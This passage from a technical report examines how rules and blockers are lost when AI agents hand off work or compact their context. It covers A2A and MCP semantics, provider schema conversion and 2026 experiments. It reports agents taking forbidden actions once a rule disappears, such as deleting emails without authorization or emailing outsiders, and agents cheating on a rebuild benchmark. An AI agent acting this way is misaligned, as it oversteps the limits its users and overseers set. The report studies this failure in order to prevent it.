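According to the specification, clients may miss status messages if their connection drops, and messages "MUST NOT be considered a reliable delivery mechanism for critical information". Results belong in artifacts. But artifacts are outputs of the task, so the hospital's conditions, which are inputs, still have to be sent in a message.

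A2A has a mechanism that suits the blocker. An agent that needs authorization mid-task, such as human approval before a destructive action, can move the task to the state `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. It then MUST normally include a message explaining what it needs. The client can contact a person, or pass the request further up if it is itself working for another agent. But this process starts only after the agent decides to ask, and an agent that receives a softened note has no reason to ask.

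### Who can require an extension

A2A extensions can add structured data, new methods and stricter rules for messages. *Extensions*, one of the A2A project's older pages, suggests a health-care extension that would require all patient information to be encrypted and to conform to a FHIR standard. This would give the metformin order a proper structure, but the extension would also have to require fields that FHIR leaves optional, such as the maximum dose.

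Extensions are off by default. According to A2A Protocol's *Extensions in A2A*, the client's request lists the extensions it wants, and the agent can ignore any it doesn't support. The agent's reply SHOULD list those it activated. A careful hospital agent would check the pharmacy's card for supported extensions before sending an order, because the pharmacy already has the order by the time the reply arrives.

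An agent can mark an extension as required on its card and should then reject clients that don't use it, but clients have no matching flag. The pharmacy can refuse orders that lack an allergy field, but the hospital can't send an allergy field and require the pharmacy to reject the order if the pharmacy doesn't understand it. For handoffs, this gives the flag to the wrong side, because the sender usually knows about the constraint and the receiver doesn't.

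Other standards have solved this problem. In FHIR, for example, a sender can add a modifier extension to a record, and a receiver that doesn't understand the extension must not ignore it. An A2A message could carry a FHIR record with such an extension, but the obligation would come from FHIR, so only a receiver that processes the data as FHIR would honor it.

AP2, a payments protocol that extends A2A, puts some of the conditions on a purchase in separate fields. In a sample message, these fields record whether the user must confirm the shopping cart, whether the purchase has to be refundable and when the instruction expires. The merchant's agent MUST NOT produce a cart for payment before it has collected all the information that affects the price or contents. The shopper's request is still free text, "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", so the agent has to interpret the size.

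### The prescription in both formats

A complete A2A message for the metformin order could look like this:

```json
{
  "messageId": "rx-1",
  "role": "ROLE_USER",
  "parts": [
    { "text": "Repeat metformin 500 mg modified-release. Dispense nothing until a pharmacist has confirmed a new kidney test." },
    { "data": { "maxDailyDoseMg": 1000, "allergies": ["tartrazine"] } }
  ]
}
```

The message would still be valid without the second sentence or the data part. In MCP, an agent can send the same facts only as arguments the pharmacy has already defined.

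| Constraint | Place in an MCP tool call | Place in an A2A message |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 1,000 mg a day | An argument such as `max_daily_mg` | Text or structured data |
| Tartrazine allergy | An argument such as `excluded_ingredients` | Text or structured data |
| Kidney-test blocker | A `kidney_test_id` that the server looks up, or a request for confirmation during the call | Text or structured data; the pharmacy can also pause the task for authorization |
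| What obliges the receiver to read it | The server MUST validate the arguments it has defined | Nothing in the core protocol; an extension can add a duty |

With MCP, the developer of the receiving tool decides what a sender can express. A hospital agent can't pass on the allergy if the pharmacy's tool has no field for it. With A2A, the sender can write anything, but the receiver doesn't have to use it. Many systems will combine the two, with A2A between the organizations and MCP inside the pharmacy. The allergy could then arrive in the A2A message and be lost when the pharmacy agent calls its dispensing tool.

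Even if a limit arrives in `max_daily_mg` and passes validation, the pharmacy's software may not use it. Neither protocol covers the code that would compare the limit with the dose on the label.

### Two reviews of the protocols

The survey by Yuan and colleagues rates 18 agent protocols' support for nine features as full, partial, or little to none, based on the protocols' official specifications and stated goals. Thirteen get the full rating for transport (message delivery), and most also define schemas. Support is much rarer for the features the survey calls semantic: asking for clarification, keeping a shared context, and verifying that an action matches the intended meaning. MCP gets the lowest rating on all three. A2A gets the full rating for clarification and context and a partial rating for verification.

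These ratings show what the designers emphasized, and some are debatable. The survey gives A2A full marks for clarification, yet elsewhere it says that current protocols lack built-in ways to repair a misunderstanding. The A2A specification supports the high rating, since it defines a state for requesting more input and includes an example in which an agent asks where the user wants to fly from and to. By the same standard, MCP's low mark for clarification looks too harsh, because MCP servers have been able to request missing information from users since June 2025.

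Kang and Diponegoro examine five protocols: MCP, A2A, ACP, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and ERC-8004, a proposal for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain. They look for six features that a community of agents would need to make decisions together, including voting, a record of dissent, escalation to a human and an audit trail. MCP and A2A each score 1 out of 12, and no protocol scores more than 2. They find no native escalation to a human in any of the five.

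This last finding depends on a strict definition of full support, which requires a protocol to define both the conditions under which a decision goes to a human authority and the mechanism for sending it there. Kang and Diponegoro therefore exclude MCP's requests for user input, because these have no thresholds for risk or confidence. But A2A's authorization state seems to fit their category for partial support, since it provides a mechanism without the conditions. ANP may also need to be reassessed, because Yuan and colleagues report that its agent descriptions include policies on human authorization. The analysis used MCP's schema of November 2025, but the July revision changed only how a server requests input and added no rule about when it must.

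For the metformin order, "ask a pharmacist" is useful only with the conditions "before dispensing, if the kidney test is unconfirmed". Those conditions are missing, so the developer has to supply them.

An official A2A extension partly addresses loss of origin. It adds identifiers that let developers trace a request across several systems, but it does not define a tamper-evident record of decisions. A developer could use the identifiers to follow the metformin order from hospital to pharmacy, but they would not by themselves establish that a kidney specialist set the 1,000 mg limit.

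### The case for thin protocols

Many protocol designers would regard these gaps as deliberate. An Agentic AI Foundation article describes the central idea of MCP's July revision as keeping the core "smaller and clearer". A2A's documentation presents extensions as a way to adapt the protocol to a field without fragmenting the common standard.

There are good reasons to leave domain-specific meaning out of a general protocol. KQML and FIPA ACL could express richer meaning, but few developers adopted them. A general protocol also has to serve weather queries and flight bookings as well as prescriptions, and its designers are not well qualified to define a kidney-test rule. HL7 has spent decades developing health vocabularies, and a data part can carry HL7 records unchanged. A pharmacy that enforces the blocker in its own software is also safer than one that relies on every hospital to send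 the right field.

Yuan and colleagues argue that when a protocol has no means of aligning meaning, developers still have to do it themselves, in prompts, wrappers and the code that coordinates the agents. Such a fix may work well for one hospital and one pharmacy, but the next pharmacy needs another. Over time, these private fixes recreate the incompatibility that a common protocol was meant to remove.

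Kang and Diponegoro also found no A2A extension for collective decisions, although the protocol had been public for more than six months. That is weak evidence about demand, since few companies may want agents that vote. AP2 suggests that extensions appear when an industry has money at stake.

The argument for thin protocols is strongest for vocabulary and weaker for features that apply in any domain. A flag that means "reject this message if you cannot process this part" would work for allergies, refunds and flight dates without a shared ontology. So would a field that names who set a condition. A2A could add either to its core and stay small, though the flag would make some handoffs fail that now go through. Developers might then ignore the flag, or senders might attach it to everything.

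### Proposals for a semantic layer

Yuan and colleagues describe what a layer for meaning should add to delivery and format. The layer starts with a task specification that software can check. For each operation, the specification lists what must be true before it runs, what will be true afterwards and what evidence it needs. For the metformin order, the precondition would be a confirmed kidney test, and the result would be modified-release tablets without tartrazine.

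Translators would then convert between the two sides' schemas using versioned mappings and record which rule they applied. If a mapping were ambiguous or lost information, the layer would request clarification or refer the case to a human. The pharmacy's single code for four different tablets would trigger such a request. A checker would compare the plan with the specification before each action and the result with the specification afterward, and give reasons for each verdict.

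This design addresses most of what went wrong with the prescription, but it does not help with the omitted allergy if the hospital agent also leaves it out of the task specification. It also has the same problem as KQML and FIPA ACL, since people would have to write and maintain the preconditions and mappings. Language models could draft them with much less work, though they might miss the same things.

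Kang and Diponegoro propose a separate layer for collective decisions. Its messages would let an agent challenge a claim, demand evidence for it or vote on it. For example, a later agent that doubted the 1,000 mg limit would have a standard way to request its source. Current protocols could transport these messages but would not interpret them.

Neither proposal has experimental support so far; one comes from a survey and the other from an analysis of specifications. Researchers have tried narrower remedies, such as holding constraints as signed state, but those trials don't show that a general semantic layer would work. A direct test would run the same agents on the same tasks with and without the layer and count how often they break a constraint. It should also record the hours people spend writing preconditions and mappings, since that kind of work held back the earlier languages.

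## Converting tool definitions between formats

A rule in a tool's schema can still be lost in the application that connects the tool to a model. This application fetches the tool's definition from an MCP server and rewrites it in the format that its model provider accepts. Moving the schema from a field called `inputSchema` to one called `parameters` doesn't change its meaning. But each provider accepts only part of JSON Schema, so the application has to handle the rules that its provider doesn't accept.

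The provider puts the converted definition in the text that the model reads. OpenAI's *Function calling*, for example, says that tool definitions go into the system message, which holds the model's general instructions. In strict mode, the provider also turns the schema into a grammar for the decoder, the software that picks each next piece of the model's output. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* calls this grammar-constrained sampling. If a field takes a whole number, the decoder blocks any character that could not be part of one, even if the model rates that character as likely. Outside strict mode, the model reads the schema but is not forced to follow it.

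### What each provider accepts

This table gives the position in OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, Anthropic's *Structured outputs* and Google's *Structured outputs* on the dates shown.

| Keyword | OpenAI, 11 November 2026 | Anthropic, 1 December 2026 | Google, 11 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `minimum`, `maximum` (limits on a number) | Accepted | Error | Accepted |
| `pattern` (required form of a text) | Accepted | Accepted if simple | Not listed |
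| `$ref` (reference to another part of the schema) | Accepted | Accepted | Not listed |
| `dependentRequired` (one field requires another) | Error | Not mentioned | Not listed |
| `if`, `then`, `else` (conditions) | Error | Not mentioned | Not listed |

OpenAI's column covers its ordinary models in strict mode. Models that a customer has fine-tuned do not support the number limits or `pattern`.

Google's column needs more care because that list covers structured answers, and Google documents tool arguments separately. In April 2026, Google Cloud's *FunctionDeclaration* offered two alternative fields for tool arguments, one in the older OpenAPI style and one for JSON Schema. According to the documentation of LangChain, a programming library, the keyword `additionalProperties` makes a request fail in the OpenAPI-style field, but Google Cloud's own example for the JSON Schema field contains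 that keyword.

The lists of supported keywords also change. In the forum thread *oneOf in response_schema*, a developer reported that Google's interface had gained support for `minimum` and `maximum` in March 2025 and suspected that the documentation was out of date. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announces support for both, and for `$ref`, which the October list still leaves out.

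Strict mode also has size limits. Anthropic allows 20 strict tools per request and 24 optional fields across all of them, because each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar. A hospital assistant with 60 tools would have to leave most of them outside strict mode.

### What happens to the other keywords

An unsupported keyword often produces an error, which at least lets the developer know that a rule did not carry over. Anthropic's interface returns an error, as does OpenAI's if the developer has turned on strict mode. According to LangChain's documentation, an unknown keyword in Google's OpenAPI-style field makes the entire request fail, and the error message doesn't name the tool that caused it.

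To avoid such errors, developers write converters that delete the keywords first. *adk-gemini 0.9.0*, a converter for Google's Gemini models, lists its "destructive transforms". It strips `if`, `then` and `else`, and keeps only the first non-null alternative when a field allows several. Fenner's *agent*, a change to the Zed editor's code, deletes `exclusiveMinimum` and `exclusiveMaximum` from MCP tools before they reach Gemini. A pharmacy that used `exclusiveMinimum` to require a dose above zero would lose that rule, and neither the pharmacy nor the model would receive an error.

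Some deletions are unnecessary. The blog post *ai sdk google silently strips minitems maxitems* reports that one version of the AI SDK, a toolkit for several providers, removed limits on list length before sending schemas to Google. Google's October list includes those limits, so a converter that still removes them discards a rule the provider accepts. Developers have to keep revising this code. In a later change to Zed, for example, Fenner removed a workaround for the keyword `default` because Google's interface had apparently started to accept it.

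Anthropic's software helpers take an unsupported limit out of the schema and add it to the field's description, where the model can read it. Some helpers then check the model's answer against the original schema. *AnthropicStructuredOutput*, in the separate Effect programming library, can leave the limit out of what it sends and still enforce it on the reply.

If a developer doesn't specify strict mode, OpenAI's newer interface, the Responses API, tries to adjust the schema to fit strict mode. If that fails, it falls back to best effort and reports `strict: false` in its response. One incompatible rule can therefore stop the decoder from enforcing any of the other rules in that tool, and the developer has to check the response to find out. OpenAI documented this behavior in November 2026.

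### A dose limit and a dependent field

Suppose the pharmacy from the metformin case adds two rules to its dispensing tool. The daily dose can't exceed 2,000 mg for any patient, and anyone who sends the ID of a kidney test must also name the pharmacist who confirmed it. MCP's July 2026 revision, which gave tool authors what the Agentic AI Foundation calls "a richer contract surface", allows both:

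```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "product_code": { "type": "string" },
    "daily_dose_mg": {
      "type": "integer",
      "description": "Total dose per day.",
      "maximum": 2000
    },
    "kidney_test_id": { "type": "string" },
    "confirmed_by": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["product_code", "daily_dose_mg"],
  "dependentRequired": { "kidney_test_id": ["confirmed_by"] }
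}
```

The hospital's agent runs on Anthropic's Claude in strict mode. A converter that follows the recipe of Anthropic's helpers moves the maximum into the description. Anthropic's documentation doesn't mention `dependentRequired`, so a cautious converter drops it:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "product_code": { "type": "string" },
    "daily_dose_mg": {
      "type": "integer",
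      "description": "Total dose per day. {maximum: 2000}"
    },
    "kidney_test_id": { "type": "string" },
    "confirmed_by": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["product_code", "daily_dose_mg"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

| Rule | After conversion |
|---|---|
| The dose is a whole number | The decoder enforces it |
| The call includes a product and a dose | The decoder enforces it |
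| The dose is at most 2,000 mg | The model reads it |
| A test ID needs a pharmacist's name | Gone |

As a side effect, the last line of the new schema stops the model from adding fields that the pharmacy didn't define, so an agent can no longer attach `"hold_until": "kidney test confirmed"`.

For an OpenAI model, the converter could keep the maximum, which the decoder would enforce, but it would still have to remove `dependentRequired`. OpenAI's strict mode also requires every field to be present, so the converter has to make the two optional fields required and allow them to be null.

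The pharmacy's schema accepts only text in `confirmed_by`, so it rejects calls with those nulls. If the pharmacy's developer fixes this by allowing nulls, the dependent rule stops working, because `dependentRequired` checks only whether a field is present. A call with a test ID and `"confirmed_by": null` then passes. It is safer for the hospital's application to delete the nulls before it forwards the call.

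A different design would avoid most of this. The pharmacy could put the test ID and the pharmacist's name in a single optional object and require both inside it. The decoder would then enforce the link through the object's structure. The pharmacy could also replace the maximum with an `enum`, a list of permitted values such as 500, 1000, 1500 and 2000, which Anthropic's decoder does enforce. But the object would have to be nullable for OpenAI, and a converter like adk-gemini's removes the null option. If the object were still a required field, a model would have to supply a kidney test ID even when there was no test.

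### The check at the server

Conversion changes only the copy of the schema that goes to the model. The pharmacy's server still has the original, and MCP requires it to validate every call. If the agent requests 2,500 mg, or sends a test ID without a pharmacist's name, the server rejects the call and returns an error, and the agent can try again. The deleted rule then causes a failed call, but no patient gets the wrong dose.

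This protection depends on where the developer validates calls. An application that defines its own tools and checks calls against the converted schema would accept both of those calls. As with the test ID, the server still has to look up the pharmacist's confirmation, because a model may generate a made-up name.

Neither schema can express the woman's personal limit of 1,000 mg, because the tool has one definition for all patients and 1,500 mg is a valid dose for most of them. Only code that reads her record can apply the lower limit.

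### Errors that pass validation

Some output matches the original schema but is still wrong. Google's documentation advises developers to handle output that is "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect", and OpenAI also warns that structured outputs can contain mistakes.

One such mistake is a number in the wrong unit, the kind of error that led to the loss of a NASA spacecraft. If the hospital's system records doses in grams, its agent may copy 1 into `daily_dose_mg`, which passes validation because 1 is a whole number below 2,000. A minimum of 500 would catch that error, but not the error of entering the strength of one tablet, 500 mg, instead of the daily total of 1,000 mg, since both are permitted doses. Putting the unit in the field's name helps the model, but the validator checks only the number.

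Dates can shift in a similar way. Suppose the hospital forbids dispensing before 6 December and stores this as midnight in Paris. In Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which many systems use internally, that moment is 23:00 on 5 December. If a converter changes the time to UTC and keeps only the date, it writes `2026-12-05`, which is valid but one day too early. A full timestamp with its time zone would avoid this error, though an agent can also write a valid timestamp with the wrong zone.

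An agent may read an empty allergy field as "none" when the answer is unknown. A null is just as ambiguous, and OpenAI's strict mode makes nulls common. The pharmacy could add a required field with the values "none known", "not asked" and "listed", so that the sender has to choose one. But OpenAI cautions that a model will always try to follow the schema and may invent content if the input is unrelated to it. An agent could fill in "none known" when its handoff record doesn't mention allergies.

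Conversion can even create the empty field. Suppose the pharmacy adds a field called `conditions` that accepts any names and values, so that hospitals can send rules it did not foresee. Anthropic's decoder permits only field names that the schema lists, and the schema lists none for this field. According to Anthropic's documentation, its Python and TypeScript kits send such a field as an object with no properties, so Claude can return only `{}`. The pharmacy would receive a valid but empty set of conditions from every hospital using those kits, even if the agent had read the kidney-test rule and was trying to pass it on. The Java and Ruby kits raise an error instead. Anthropic recommends a list of name-and-value pairs, which the decoder can handle.

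### Measurements of tool calls

*Better Models*, a developer's report from July 2026, says that two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added invented fields when they called the file-editing tool in Pi, a coding program, while older Claude models did not. The tool takes pairs of old and new text, and the models appended fields such as `requireUnique` or `notes`. When the developer repeatedly continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 made this mistake about 20% of the time, and strict mode eliminated it.

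That rate comes from a session already known to trigger the problem, and a fresh request to edit a file did not reproduce it. In the faulty calls the developer inspected, the text to be replaced and its replacement were correct. Pi rejected the calls and prompted the model to retry, so the errors caused delays but no incorrect edits.

The developer hypothesizes that Anthropic trains its models with Claude Code, its own coding program, or something like it, but Anthropic's training setup is not public. According to the developer's reading of its compressed source code, Claude Code silently discards unknown fields, so a model in training would be penalized little for inventing them. Whatever causes models to invent fields, a program that discards unknown fields would also discard a condition such as `hold_until`.

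Fox (2026) tested whether better schemas improve tool calls. Fox built an MCP server that adds expenses to a database, then varied how fully the schema described and restricted fields such as the category and the date, and compared several models. The results favored stricter schemas less clearly than Fox had confidently expected after a year of building such servers. Expenses may be an easy case, because a model can guess what a date field needs but not that a pharmacy wants the name of the pharmacist who confirmed a test.

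In the thread *MCP Input parameter is coerce to any rendering it's usage non-existant*, a developer reported that ChatGPT, unlike Claude, did not recognize the structure of a search filter for French laws and sent it in the wrong form. The developer did not know the cause.

Neither Fox's test nor the Pi test measured how often agents break a rule that a converter has deleted. Fox changed the schema by hand, and the invented fields in the Pi test appeared even though the tool's schema did not allow them. Provider and converter documentation shows that rules disappear or turn into text, but how many wrong calls follow depends on the model, the rule and whether the server still checks it.

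## Experiments on a single handoff or summary

In the metformin case, the pharmacy agent dispensed the tablets because the message described the kidney test as "recommended". Two experiments from 2026 measured how often models make this kind of mistake. Sun and colleagues gave an agent a weakened handoff record from another agent and observed what it did next. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested agents continuing from a summary of their own earlier work. Both studies kept the original rule fixed and varied what the acting model could read about it, so the record is the likely cause of any difference in behavior.

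### A missing approval

The tasks in the first study are invented office requests, such as exporting customer data, changing an audit log or sharing a document outside the company. In each, an unresolved blocker forbids some of the available actions. One model call, the reviewer, reads the full record and identifies the blocker. A second call writes the handoff record. A third, the executor, sees the handoff record but not the policy or the true approval status, and picks an action from a list. The reviewer found the blocker in all 1,296 episodes, so none of the failures came from the reviewer missing it.

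In one example, an agent has to send a redacted vendor summary before a deadline. Sharing it outside the company requires a security review, and the reviewer points out that the approval is missing. The handoff record still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that somebody will complete later. The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing and requests the send anyway.

The approval is mentioned at every stage, but it is no longer binding once the handoff record describes it as a formality. To measure this change, the researchers checked the records for the four parts of a blocker: the stop, the prerequisite (here the security approval), the owner who can grant it, and the fallback (such as requesting the approval).

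A record kept the blocker in force if it presented the blocker as active, included a fallback and did not soften the stop to a caveat or a later check. The paper's opposite category, "deactivation", covers both records that softened the blocker and records that left out important fields. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) separates omission from softening more strictly. It distinguishes between a rule that disappears from what the model sees and a recap that keeps something that looks like the rule but permits more than the original did. Checking whether the rule is visible catches only the first problem.

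Six model configurations each went through the following conditions:

| What happened to the blocker | Episodes | Weakened or lost | Fallback lost | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on unchanged (four controls) | 336 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Responsibility deferred | 120 | 76.7% | Not reported separately | 60.8% |
| Four other single-step changes | 480 | 35.4% | Not reported separately | 27.1% |
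| Multi-step compression | 72 | 97.2% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated assurances of low risk | 72 | 76.4% | 38.9% | 33.3% |
| Plan presented before the blocker | 72 | 65.3% | 34.7% | 29.2% |
| "Restart state" | 72 | 50.0% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Compression that kept the fields | 72 | 27.8% | 2.8% | 0% |

When responsibility was deferred, the record named no one who had to grant the approval and left it to the next agent as an optional check. In the metformin case, this would be a note that the pharmacy can look at the kidney test if it wants to. The four other single-step changes put a deadline first, summarized who was responsible, described a consensus or cited a precedent.

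Part of the scoring relied on status flags that the model writing the record filled in about its own work. As a check, five other models judged 240 records without knowing which condition they came from. By majority vote, they found the blocker weakened in 1.6% of the records meant to preserve it and 90.5% of the rest. Their verdicts on the owner field matched the original scoring only 65% of the time, so the figures for that field are the least reliable.

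### Weakened records and forbidden actions

Multi-step compression damaged more records than deferred responsibility did, but led to about half as many forbidden actions. The first rate measures damage to the record, and the second measures what one executor did with it. A compressed record may still contain a safe option, whereas a record that leaves approval to the executor comes close to giving permission. In one deferral example, an old note in memory looked like an authorization, and the executor was left with a vague duty to check.

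The fallback figures fit this explanation. In the "restart state" condition, half the records lost the blocker's force but all kept the fallback, and forbidden actions almost disappeared. In conditions where a third or more of the records lost the fallback, forbidden actions rose to around 30%. This pattern comes from only a handful of conditions, and the scoring may have contributed to it. If neither the executor nor the record named an action, the researchers counted the task's fallback as the chosen action, and the fallback is always safe.

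The ranking of the two conditions may not be stable either. In a separate panel with 48 episodes per procedure, two harsher kinds of compression damaged every record and led to forbidden actions in 83.3% and 79.2% of episodes. But those procedures also added text implying that everyone had agreed to deliver, so compression alone may not explain the higher rates. A light summary in the same panel weakened 25% of records and led to no forbidden actions. In versions of the test rebuilt in two common agent frameworks, AutoGen and LangGraph, compression led to at least as many forbidden actions as deferral, though each condition had only eight episodes.

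Across all conditions, including the controls, the share of damaged records also varied widely by model, from 16.2% for Qwen3.5-397B to 70.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro without extended reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini damaged 22.7% of records but never took a forbidden action. Extended reasoning didn't reliably help. DeepSeek V4 Pro took forbidden actions in 58.3% of episodes with it and 43.1% without it.

### How far the blocker results apply

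The researchers told the executor to treat the handoff record as authoritative, to choose a safe alternative if the record contained an explicit blocker, and not to treat a caveat as a blocker. The 60.8% therefore applies to a receiver that trusts the record completely and has been told to ignore soft warnings, and doesn't measure how often a more cautious agent would go ahead. When the researchers instead told the executor to check for authorization, it almost never took the forbidden action, even though the records were just as damaged.

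This instruction could not have caused the damage to the records, because another model call had already written them. But the conditions steered that call. A model asked to write a handoff that delegates an unresolved approval will often delegate it, so 76.7% is not an estimate of how often agents do this unprompted. The light summary's 25% rate is probably closer to that of an ordinary handoff.

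In the "multi-step" conditions, a single model response simulated every stage and produced the final record, so no chain of separate agents passed the blocker along. The tasks were also simpler than most real work, with fixed permissions and a short list of actions. The executor had no source beyond the text it received, whereas a pharmacy agent may be able to open the hospital's record or telephone someone.

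### Context compaction

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, measured in tokens (words and word fragments). According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the program that runs an agent usually replaces older working text with a summary when the total reaches 90–95% of that limit. Chen cites developers who do this at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens to save money and time.

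Compaction works like a handoff from an agent to itself. The later agent may be the same model, but it can no longer read what the earlier one read. The summary is meant to keep the work going. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's default prompt, which includes a request for "the state, next steps, learnings etc." but no separate request for rules.

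Each of Chen's tasks begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent works through many harmless steps and then receives a request that would break the rule, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, here a recipient outside the company's domain. This makes violations easier to count than in studies where another model judges them.

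The study covered 1,323 episodes across seven models and nine tasks, with 189 episodes per condition. Several conditions tested deliberate attacks or a defense. No model broke the rule when the full history was available, but after ordinary compaction, models broke it in 30% of episodes. The rate was 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0% for GLM-5.1.

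Chen also had a model judge whether the rule was still in the compacted text. The rule was violated in none of the 90 episodes where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. Some of these episodes included deliberate attacks. In a smaller sample with only ordinary compaction, there were violations in none of the 18 episodes where the rule survived and in 40% of the 63 where it didn't. Zero violations in 18 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%, so the smaller sample doesn't establish that a surviving rule is always obeyed.

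Models that never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes, so an agent that has lost a rule behaves roughly as if it had never received it. DeepSeek took the forbidden action in 16 of 27 episodes (59%) after compaction and in 10 of 27 (37%) without a rule. Chen argues from this that compaction can be worse than giving no rule, but chance could easily produce such a difference.

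A long history could also make a model overlook a rule that is still in it. Chen tested this with GLM-5.1, which never broke the rule when given an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. The model broke the rule in 60% of episodes when given a summary that omitted it, and in none when Chen put the rule back. At that length, the violations came from the rule's omission rather than the amount of text.

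### Company rules and general safety norms

Five of the nine tasks involved company rules that no model could guess, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write only in English. The other four involved general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the company rules and by 6 points for the safety norms.

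This difference doesn't mean that summaries preserve safety norms better. Models often refuse to disclose a social security number even without a rule against it, because developers have trained them to refuse. A summary can therefore omit the rule with little effect on behavior, so counting only violations probably underestimates how often safety norms disappear from summaries.

The woman's 1,000 mg limit is more like the spending limit, because a model's training data would not include her specialist's decision. A test that used only well-known medical dangers could therefore make a hospital's agent look much safer than it is.

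### Where the rule was stored and how long the summary was

Chen placed the same rule in different parts of the working text, using three models and the five company rules:

| Where the agent received the rule | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 points |
| User's instruction | 50 points |
| Memory entry | 45 points |
| Tool result | 33 points |

Compaction in this test left the system message untouched, so the zero in the first row is almost guaranteed. The result is still useful to developers who can put a rule in the system message. The hospital agent, however, would find the dose limit in the patient's record, which arrives as a tool result.

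Chen also varied the length of the summary. With a 300-word limit, the rule survived in 88% of cases and violations occurred in 7%. With a 15-word limit, the rule survived in 23% and violations rose to 28%. DeepSeek's violations rose from 20% to 65%.

Chen also deliberately kept summaries short in the main experiment, so the overall 30% depends heavily on that choice and is weak evidence about a program that allows longer summaries. The violation rate among agents that have already lost the rule should depend less on summary length, but it does depend on the request. Chen made each request tempting by choosing a forbidden action that was normal and helpful in every other respect. The agent was also told to respond with a single final tool call, which left little room to ask a question first.

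Some compaction methods drop messages instead of summarizing them. In one comparison, keeping only the most recent messages led to violations in 38% of episodes, compared with 26% for model-written summaries. A method that also kept the oldest message led to none, because that message contained the rule. This method would not protect a limit that the agent discovered halfway through the job.

Chen repeated the experiment with the memory components of existing agent frameworks, using 20 runs each, to see whether the effect was specific to the test program. With LangMem's summarizer, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of runs and GLM-5.1 in 70%. GLM-5.1 had kept the rule perfectly in the main experiment, so a model that summarizes well in one program may not do so in another.

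### The summarizing model and the acting model

One model can write the summary and another can act on it. Chen tried all nine combinations of three models, with 15 episodes for each. The figures show how often the acting model broke the rule:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

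Chen concludes that the summarizing model determines the outcome and the acting model does not. The first claim is well supported. With GLM's summaries, violations stayed at or below 13% for every acting model, but GLM itself broke the rule in 53% of episodes when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries. GLM followed the rule mostly because its own summaries included it.

The acting model also affects the violation rate. With DeepSeek's summaries, violations ranged from 33% when Claude acted to 93% when DeepSeek did. Claude may be more cautious by default, or better at detecting that the summary omits something. Replacing the summarizer with a cheaper model can change an agent's behavior even if the acting model stays the same.

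### Rules in longer sessions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in an independent test. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". They compacted its history at 100,000 tokens, then told it to continue without authorizing any deletions. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails after compaction in 30 of them.

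The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 of the sessions, and 28 of those ended in a deletion (37%, very close to Chen's 38% and 40%). There were also two deletions in the 25 sessions where the instruction had survived. When the researchers had the user repeat the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Some of the summaries had changed the task to deleting promotional emails and spam, and restoring the rule did not correct that description. So an agent can break a rule that it has in full, although this never happened in Chen's study when the rule survived.

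In a larger test, Wang, Zhang and colleagues inserted instructions of this kind into long histories and checked whether the summaries kept them. On average, 17% survived. With one type of history, survival was around 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the history grew to 100,000, although the summaries stayed about the same length. Instructions near the end survived more often than those at the beginning. Calling an instruction an important constraint also helped, but no combination of wording and summarizer in that comparison preserved more than 38% of the instructions.

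The researchers built some of those histories by joining many separate conversations on similar topics, and they suggest that the weaker connection between conversations may partly explain the low survival there. Salle and colleagues found much higher survival in real coding sessions. They extracted 269 requirements that users had stated before a compaction, and 81% were still in the summary. Over a third of the requirements were feature requests, which rarely disappeared because they are part of the main task. Without them, survival was about 74%, still far above the 17% average in the inserted-instruction test. Differences in the models and sessions probably account for much of the remaining gap.

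But in the real sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of feature requests, compared with 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what not to do or touch. At those rates, a summary would nearly always keep a request for a new button but would lose an instruction not to touch the payment code more than a third of the time. In the metformin case, "repeat 500 mg modified-release" resembles a feature request, and the kidney-test rule resembles an instruction about what not to do.

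Salle and colleagues also ran agents on a benchmark where they had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not copying the original. The first summary lost about one of the three rules on average, even though the summarizing prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist. Across all compactions, an average of 2.7 rules were missing for GPT-5.3-Codex and 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. Later summaries lost more because each one started from the previous one.

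However, cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so a lost rule cannot explain why it started. The researchers suggest that breaking a rule could even cause its omission, since an agent that is already breaking it has little reason to repeat it in a summary. A missing rule followed by a violation therefore does not show that the omission caused the violation. Chen's comparison of the same request before and after compaction is much stronger evidence on that point.

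### Why summaries keep facts and lose limits

*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) also compares how well facts and limits on their use survive, using privacy rules. In each of 36 scenarios written for the study, one agent summarizes a conversation for another. The conversation contains facts the next agent needs, such as a meeting time, and limits on private details, such as "for the coordinator only". A model scored how well each survived, from 0 for absent to 1 for fully preserved.

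| Model | Limits, ordinary conditions | Limits, 25-word summary | Facts, 25-word summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
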